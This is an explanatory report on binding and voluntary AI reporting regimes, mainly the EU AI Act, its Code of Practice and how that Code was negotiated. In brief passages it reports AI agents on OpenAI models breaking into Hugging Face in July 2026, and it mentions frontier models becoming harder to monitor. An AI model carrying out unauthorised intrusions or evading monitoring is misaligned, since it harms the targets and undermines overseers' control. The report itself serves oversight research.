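# Mandatory supranational reporting regimes for frontier AI developers

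## What reporting above the national level means and where it exists

A mandatory supranational reporting regime is a law, made above the national level, that requires companies with the most capable AI models to tell a public authority which models they have, how they manage the risks and what has gone wrong. The main working example in December 2026 is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Its duties for developers of large, multi-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

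A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. The AI Act instead regulates the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model". *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) summarises such a model as one that has learned from a large amount of data, shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes of July 2026.

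The heaviest duties apply to providers of models "with systemic risk", which are presumed to include every model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers and the frontier developers are mostly, but not entirely, the same companies. A company that keeps a frontier model in-house, or sells it only outside Europe, has not put it on the EU market. An old model can also stay above the threshold long after better ones have overtaken it.

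### Regulations, directives, treaties and voluntary standards

A supranational rule comes from a body above the state and binds the states themselves. In the EU, it can also bind companies directly, depending on its legal form.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a developer can owe the Commission a report without a vote in any national parliament. The AI Act is a regulation, and its last article, *Article 113 entry into force and application*, ends with the standard wording that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each member state must pass its own laws to achieve that result, a step called transposition. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 gave governments until July 2024 to write into national law a duty on large companies to publish information about their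 environmental and social impact. Until a government does so, the directive itself places no duty on companies in that country.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and normally affects companies only through the measures each state takes at home. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, governments declare certain chemical plants to an international organisation in The Hague, and each government must first collect the data from its own industry.

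ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company adopts it because it sees some benefit or because its customers insist. EU law, however, attaches legal consequences to some voluntary documents. A company that follows a "harmonised standard", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. The AI Act uses this presumption and gives codes of practice a lesser role.

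### What developers report, and to whom

Developers report on a model and its risks before or around its release. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The provider must also keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation ready for the authorities. The notification rule fits awkwardly with the Act's exclusion of research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, because the two-week period can start while the model is still in training.

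The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to send relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

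Periodic reports on risk management describe the company more than any single model. They cover who checks what before a release, how the company protects its models against theft, and whether it kept the previous year's commitments. This kind of reporting has the weakest legal basis in the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the risks, but the chapter sets no schedule for reporting on that work. Regular reporting appears only in Article 56, as something the AI Office should aim to obtain from companies that take part in a code of practice. Signing a code is voluntary, so a regulator that wants routine reports on how a developer runs its safety work depends first on the developer having signed.

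Reporting to a regulator is different from publication. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the current text of that provision, shows the difference. Providers give technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and confidentiality rules protect it. Companies that build the model into their own products receive separate information about its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

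Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed sorting information in a similar way in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), before the Act's duties began. Only governments would receive details of training runs and planned applications. Evidence about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers. Developers would have to contribute their own evidence to receive it, so that none could collect warnings from competitors while withholding information about its own failures.

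Confidential reporting can give governments very useful information that would be dangerous to publish, such as an evaluation showing that a model can help with a biological weapon. Companies will also disclose things in confidence that they would never put on their websites. But outsiders cannot check confidential reports, so the system depends heavily on the office that receives them. Kolt and colleagues say such an office needs the ability to keep secrets, the technical competence to understand what it reads, the authority and resources to act, and enough independence to act impartially. They add that governments would have to build this combination, which would take considerable time and talent.

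### Why governments want the reports

The main reason to require reporting is that developers know far more about their models than regulators do. A developer has the training records, the test results and the logs of what its systems did. A government without access to them learns only what the company announces and what journalists or victims discover. As an example of this gap, Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where supervisors get privileged access to new products.

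Kolt and his co-authors expect reporting to inform officials, but they also argue that developers could learn from each other's failures, and that a company has a reason to do its safety tests properly if it knows somebody will examine them. They do not measure whether reporting has made any AI model safer. But their arguments come partly from inside the industry, since Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two of his co-authors gave it as their affiliation.

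Public collections of incidents fill little of the gap. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all of tangible harm from systems already in use. It did not track near misses, vulnerabilities or foreseen risks, which a regulator would most want to hear about while it could still act.

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Months later, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a report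 by the news site Rapporteur relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Only the developers can answer much of this. The Commission's question about the number of incidents suggests that the information it already had was not enough to establish that number.

### Why a rule above the state

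AI models cross borders more easily than most products. A developer in California can offer the same model in all twenty-seven EU countries at once. The European Commission's case for regulating general-purpose models starts from this reach. In its answers to common questions, the Commission explains that these models form the basis for a range of other AI systems in Europe and worldwide. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of her remarks to the Financial Times.

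National reporting rules have two weaknesses. A developer may avoid a strict country's rules by moving its headquarters or by dealing with a more lenient regulator next door. And if every country writes its own rules, one model may be subject to many different forms, deadlines and definitions of an incident, some of which contradict each other. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) addresses the second problem through its legal basis. Its preamble cites Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns personal data, and Article 114, which allows the EU to align national laws where differences between them would obstruct the single market. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also notes that the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

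The Act deals with avoidance by covering any provider who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. A provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, they must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source providers don't have to appoint a representative unless their model carries systemic risk.

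Not all of this depends on the regime being supranational, since a single large country could make the same demand of anyone who wants to sell there. The EU adds one rule and one office for all its members, and a market that few developers want to abandon. The problem of conflicting rules remains outside the EU, and the EU can make it worse. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and Soares reports growing criticism of the EU's digital rules in general from the Trump administration. The Act also excludes national security, so providers do not have to tell the AI Office about models they supply exclusively for military or intelligence purposes.

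### The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models

Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) sets two levels of obligations. All providers of general-purpose models must draw up the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Providers who release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) and basic technical information, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include cyberattacks, incidents with nuclear,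 radiological, biological or chemical materials, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

The chapter's duties applied from 2 August 2025, a year ahead of most of the Act, because these models were developing and spreading so quickly. The article on fines was delayed, as the text at ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, and the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose penalties only on 2 August 2026. For twelve months, providers therefore had binding duties but faced no penalty for ignoring them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision that year was very cooperative. It quickly became more formal, and before the end of August 2026 the AI Office had sent its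 first requests for information, which are formal demands that a provider hand over documents or answers.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. This extra time should matter less each month for frontier models, since developers replace their best models quickly and every new one is subject to the rules immediately.

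The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The National Law Review lists the belief that the whole Act has been delayed as a common misconception among companies.

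### The Code of Practice

Providers can meet their legal duties under Chapter V by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models, and sends the AI Office a Model Report on each systemic-risk model around its release. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

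The Commission says that signing the Code reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Signing does not give a provider the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must use "alternative adequate means" to show that it fulfils them, which the Commission assesses. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Soares notes that Meta has not signed any of the Code.

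It is less clear how free the choice is in practice. Mätzler describes the AI Office as expecting providers to sign the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That goes further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to comply with its own provisions, not with the Code's chapters. This is one practitioner's wording and may be imprecise. But if it reflects how officials read the answers they receive, they already use the Code to assess companies that never signed it.

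### Binding regimes elsewhere

Other governments' binding rules are all national or sub-national. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois are state statutes. China's national rules require providers of certain public AI services to file with the country's internet regulator. None of these governments can receive a report on behalf of another, so a developer active in several jurisdictions has to work out separately what each one requires.

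## Deciding whether voluntary reporting is enough

Frontier developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023, nearly two years before the AI Act obliged any of them to report. Governments were already collecting voluntary promises from them, and the White House was still doing so in September 2026. Anyone who proposes a binding duty therefore has to explain what it would add. There is a fair amount of evidence on how well companies keep voluntary promises, but very little on whether they do better under binding rules, because those rules are so new.

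### How the voluntary schemes work

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed them and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, including when it might decide not to release a model. The companies address these frameworks to the public, not to an authority. No official body checks them, and a company that publishes nothing risks only its reputation.

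According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU set out at the same summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that help someone acquire a biological weapon. Those thresholds would have given the companies a common standard for judging risk. But in November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still listed the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of the companies' frameworks.

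In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, used its Hiroshima Process to draw up a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body that compares its members' policies, to find a way of monitoring who follows the code. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a standard set of questions on an OECD website, which publishes the answers. The OECD encourages participants to update their reports every year, but those that stop reporting face no penalty. It lists participants under a Hiroshima "brand" but stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

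Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a non-profit that publishes technical reports, including some on implementing safety frameworks. Members can also exchange information about risks through the Forum, but that information goes to competitors, not to a regulator. The Forum has no public power to punish a member that ignores its guidance.

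Any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, and pay a certification body to audit its procedures. An organisation that fails the audit can lose its certificate. The audit covers how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and corrects mistakes, so the certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe. The organisation also has no duty to send the audit report to a government.

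The newest scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page accord sets out four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and stops them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

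These reports stay inside the company, and the signatories do not promise to send them to the government or publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies say they will meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring.

An American executive order issued in June 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation, encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

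### Whether companies keep their promises

The most detailed test concerns eight older commitments to the White House, which fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing by outsiders, protection against theft and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met each one, accepting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

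The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell those models. The most relevant result for voluntary reporting to public authorities is that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

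The companies also did badly on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. (The results section of Wang and colleagues gives 22.9%, which can't be right if, as they also write, eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds.) The companies' best result, 92% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models, and many of those got the points despite having nothing to watermark. The other half averaged 84%.

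These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and the companies had never promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company may have excellent protection against theft and good reasons not to describe it. But the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the promises or tell the public about them, so an outsider can't distinguish a company that quietly kept its word from one that did nothing.

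Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may not explain the gap, because the Forum's members are also among the largest developers and were among the first to sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. High scores under any voluntary scheme are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the companies that join may be those that would have behaved well anyway.

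Vague wording explains some of the poor results, since nobody can say exactly when a company has "empowered" its safety team. But developers have also been slow to act on a specific promise. At the British summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four of them agreed to give government testers access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

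The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least one part of the commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* simply lists what each company has published. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it showed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, now including Meta and xAI. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

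The existing frameworks commit the companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development.

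This is a demanding standard for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They took the criteria largely from an earlier proposal by one of their team, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. They also scored only the companies' documents, so the scores don't measure conduct. But a framework should let outsiders know what the company will do, and the researchers found that these documents make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

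Wang and colleagues found similar limits when they reviewed other scoring projects, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators each year. All of these projects are limited by a lack of information about what happens inside companies, and almost all find large differences between developers.

The Hiroshima reports are easier to compare, but there are few of them. The OECD published the first 19 in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and only 25 organisations had reported by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month, the OECD replaced the questionnaire with a simpler version that asks model developers, application developers and users of AI different questions. More than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026), whose next review will include reports received by 1 September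 2026.

That looks like rapid growth, but the list of pledges leaves out several frontier AI developers. Anthropic and Google, which had both agreed to take part in the first round, are missing, as are Meta and xAI. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. The list does include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, along with the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school. A pledge from a small company may be valuable for other purposes, but it gives a government no information about the most capable models.

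Some also doubt the quality of the answers. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university observatory in Mexico, relays recommendations for more structured guidance, so that readers can compare reports, and for more detail about auditing, so that they can tell what an organisation does from what it intends to do. It also relays a call for stronger incentives to take part.

### The case for voluntary standards

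Voluntary schemes are fast. Seven companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and the Act's duties for their models began two years later. Sources in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the promises a good first step that let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. This argument holds up well, because the safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily are now part of the EU's Code of Practice and California's law. Without them, legislators would have had to devise such frameworks themselves.

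Voluntary standards are also easier to revise, which matters when the technology changes this quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main training run. Ball argues that many legal thresholds would have missed these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A company can correct such a mistake in its own policy without waiting for a parliament, but it can also remove a promise that has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such changes from sensible adaptation without a record of the reasons.

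The argument from technical expertise is weaker than it first appears. Developers know more than officials about testing their models, and a good standard needs their help. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The biggest gap was in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Other industries have appointed senior risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so a shortage of expertise is a poor explanation for why most AI companies haven't.

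A better argument for voluntary reporting is that companies almost anywhere can sign up, although a voluntary scheme cannot make them report. The Seoul signatories include companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and no single legislature could have bound them all at home. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the Emirates published frameworks, but the three Chinese signatories on METR's list, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had not done so by December 2025. Neither had the French company Mistral AI or the American company Inflection AI, so geography alone doesn't explain the missing frameworks.

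Two proposals are meant to keep the advantages of private standards while giving companies a stronger reason to comply. In the first, from July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under federal oversight. The industry would pay for it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*.

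The body would use scores on regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Their developers would share each new model with it 30 days before release, and it would test the model for threats such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also encourage developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary, and that non-frontier models from start-ups and academic research would be exempt.

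Industry money would help pay for the scarce experts and large amounts of computing power needed to test frontier models. It would also make the testing body financially dependent on the companies it tests, and independent board members can only partly make up for that. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why companies outside America would submit to American approval. The only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the US market, which would depend on passing the tests once they had proved reliable. His scheme would therefore start as voluntary and later become binding. This is a good argument for trying out tests before making them law, but it doesn't support the view that voluntary reporting is enough in the long run.

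Ball proposes licensed private oversight instead. A government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to take part. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection against tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a single model changes too often for regulation to be based on it. They could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking competition law if they share it directly.

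This gives companies something in return for openness, which the Seoul commitments and the White House accord do not. Its value depends on the courts, because protection from lawsuits over customers' behaviour is a weak incentive for a developer that does not much fear being sued. Competition between overseers may also lead developers to choose the least demanding one. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but the scheme is still a proposal, so there is no record of how these overseers would behave.

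### The case for binding rules

A binding rule also requires reports from companies that would rather stay silent. Under a voluntary scheme, a candid company takes on the work of reporting and gives its critics material, while a competitor can decline to sign, or sign and do very little. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to that of competitors, so one company can use another's lower standard to justify its own. A legal minimum would limit their ability to do this.

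The same commitment can burden companies very differently. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies that largely do not develop models to better protect model weights. They recommend tailoring commitments to a company or to its place in the supply chain. A legislator would have to draw the same distinctions, and a bad one would be harder to correct in law than in a voluntary commitment.

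A common form can make reports comparable without legislation, so comparability is a weaker argument for a law than it may seem. The Seoul frameworks are hard to compare. Sara Hooker, then a vice-president at Cohere, told the Paris summit that her company had concentrated on privacy, security and the use of data, while others were more concerned with "sci fi, long-term risks". Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reports that she wished luck to the policymakers who had to reconcile the answers. But she also praised the Hiroshima framework for standardising some of the questions. A law is needed to make the companies that matter complete the form, and Hiroshima's list of pledges shows how many of them can be missing from a voluntary scheme.

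The best argument for a binding duty is that regulators most need information when a company has most reason to withhold it. In the White House study, companies published their capabilities but shared much less with the government. At the Paris summit, Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface objected to companies using phrases such as "we may decide" when they wrote about sharing information with governments, and she wanted the commitments put into law. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but regulators can't rely on voluntary disclosures when they plan.

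This evidence doesn't prove that binding rules work better, because the studies compare companies' behaviour with their promises or with an ideal, and have no comparison group under a binding duty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach. Companies can also answer a legal demand with vague language. But the evidence does show that voluntary reporting leaves gaps where a government most needs information, and that two years of public promises didn't close them. That is enough to justify a binding duty to report, but it doesn't show that the reports will be good.

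### A voluntary standard backed by a binding duty

The EU has combined the two approaches in the AI Act and its Code of Practice. California combines them differently. Its law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

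This arrangement keeps much of the flexibility of a voluntary standard, because experts can write the technical detail outside the legislation. It can also produce documents that a purely voluntary scheme did not. Mistral AI had no published framework on METR's list in December 2025, but it signed the whole Code, so it has to supply one to the AI Office for any systemic-risk models it provides. The public may never read it, so the regulator gains more than outside researchers do.

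The main drawback is that a regulator may end up enforcing promises that companies wrote for themselves. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a good reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". This is less of a problem for the Code than for California's law, because the Code specifies what a framework has to cover. But companies also have influence over the Code's requirements, because they are free to refuse to sign, and drafters who need their signatures have to consider how much they will accept. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said in February 2025, while the Code was still being drafted, that "we will see how many companies will be willing to sign up".

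## Negotiating a binding text

The AI Act's reporting duties came out of two negotiations. Between 2021 and 2024, the EU's institutions settled whether developers of general-purpose models should have binding duties. From autumn 2024 to July 2025, independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which spells out how a company can fulfil those duties. The second negotiation, in which developers took part directly and Parliament had no vote, decided much of the information the AI Office now receives.

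### How the EU makes a regulation

The Commission has the sole right to propose most EU laws. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt the proposal together. Each first agrees on its own version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to work out a single text. Parliament and the Council must each approve that text before the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. A law normally enters into force twenty days after publication, but legislators can set later dates for individual duties to apply, as they did in the AI Act.

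The AI Act took just over three years to go from proposal to law. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council unanimously agreed on its position in December 2022 and Parliament voted on its own in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). The trilogues began that June, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes, and led to a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

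### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It followed EU product safety law and sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. That works for software that screens job applicants, but it fits badly with a model that customers can use for almost anything.

The Council and Parliament both proposed rules to fill the gap. According to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Council's position of December 2022 added a section on general-purpose AI and placed such AI on the same level as high-risk systems. Parliament then distinguished "foundation models" from general-purpose AI and gave their developers separate obligations. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes Parliament's text as the only draft with detailed rules for these models. Under its Article 28b,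 a developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts and register the model in an EU database before putting it on the market.

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated on its behalf. The talks first moved towards a tiered system with stricter rules for more powerful models. But in November, Germany, France and Italry rejected comprehensive regulation under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both building foundation models.

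### The case for self-regulation

The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November 2023, as reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act itself, an approach they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model, and would face no sanctions at first. The Paypers reports that the paper also provided for an AI governance body.

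Their main argument, as put in a paper quoted by TechInformed, was that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". On this view, a model does no harm until somebody uses it, so the rules should apply to the use. But a company that builds a model into a hiring tool cannot find out whether the model also helps with cyberattacks, and it never sees the training records. If only users have duties, the regulator hears from companies that know much less about the model than its developer does.

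The governments' objection to "untested norms" was stronger. Even a year later, the experts drafting the Code described the science of assessing systemic risks as nascent. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker reason to let developers avoid disclosing the tests they have already done.

Their third concern was competition. An earlier idea was to bind only the major developers, most of them American. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the three governments feared this would reduce trust in smaller European companies and wanted a code that would bind every signatory, large or small.

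### What each side got in December 2023

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Taylor Wessing reports that the compromise became the basis for further talks. The final Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes as a "parallel governance track" alongside the risk classes for AI systems.

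Parliament won binding duties for developers, backed by a public supervisor and fines. It also wanted every foundation model registered in a database, but only providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission.

The three governments lost on the principle but won much of the substance. The Act's duties for ordinary general-purpose models are mostly documentation, which is fairly close to the model cards they had proposed. Heavier duties start at a threshold of computing power that smaller European developers could hope to stay below. Developers who release their models openly, as Mistral AI often did, have fewer duties. The governments also got their code, although companies that refuse to sign it must still comply with the law. They had wanted no sanctions at first, and the Act gave providers a year in which the duties were binding but there were no fines.

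The trilogues took place behind closed doors, so comparing the texts can't show which points each side traded. It does show that the negotiators postponed many of the hard questions. For example, the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but largely leaves how they should do this, and when they should report on it, to the Code.

### How the Code was drafted

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one each on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Schaake's governance group wrote the commitments on incident reports, notifications and external assessment. One of its vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had written the 2024 proposal for responsible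 reporting with Kolt.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024, after a consultation that received 427 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and sent 354 responses. They had four weeks over Christmas for the second, and sent 336. For the third, they had less than three weeks. These deadlines must have been easier to meet for a company with a legal department than for a small charity.

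More than 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Their access varied. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs from early on. The European Commission (2025) offered further workshops to providers and member states after the third draft, while the chairs planned to invite civil society and companies that build on the models to additional sessions. Parliament could question the chairs and the AI Office but could not amend the text.

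The experts missed the deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Under the Act, the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August. This gave companies a reason to accept a code they had helped to write.

### What changed between the drafts

The drafts got longer and clearer in some respects, but the chairs asked less of companies on several points that matter for reporting. Unusually, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes the chairs' reasons.

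The timing of reports is the clearest example. The first draft would have required providers to send the AI Office a safety report before the decision it concerned, especially before releasing a model. Providers feared that this would suggest they needed approval. The chairs therefore made the report due by the day of release and encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier. The providers' concern was reasonable, because the AI Act doesn't give the Commission a general power to approve models in advance. But the change removed the time the AI Office would have had to read a report and ask questions before the public could use the model.

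Providers also won an exception to the duty to announce large training runs. The first draft required companies to estimate a model's training compute in advance and notify the AI Office if the model would count as systemic-risk. The second draft exempts companies that have strong reason to believe they won't put the model on the EU market. The chairs explained that companies train some models purely for internal use or as experiments. The exception follows the Act's scope, but it means the AI Office may not learn about a powerful model that a developer uses only in-house.

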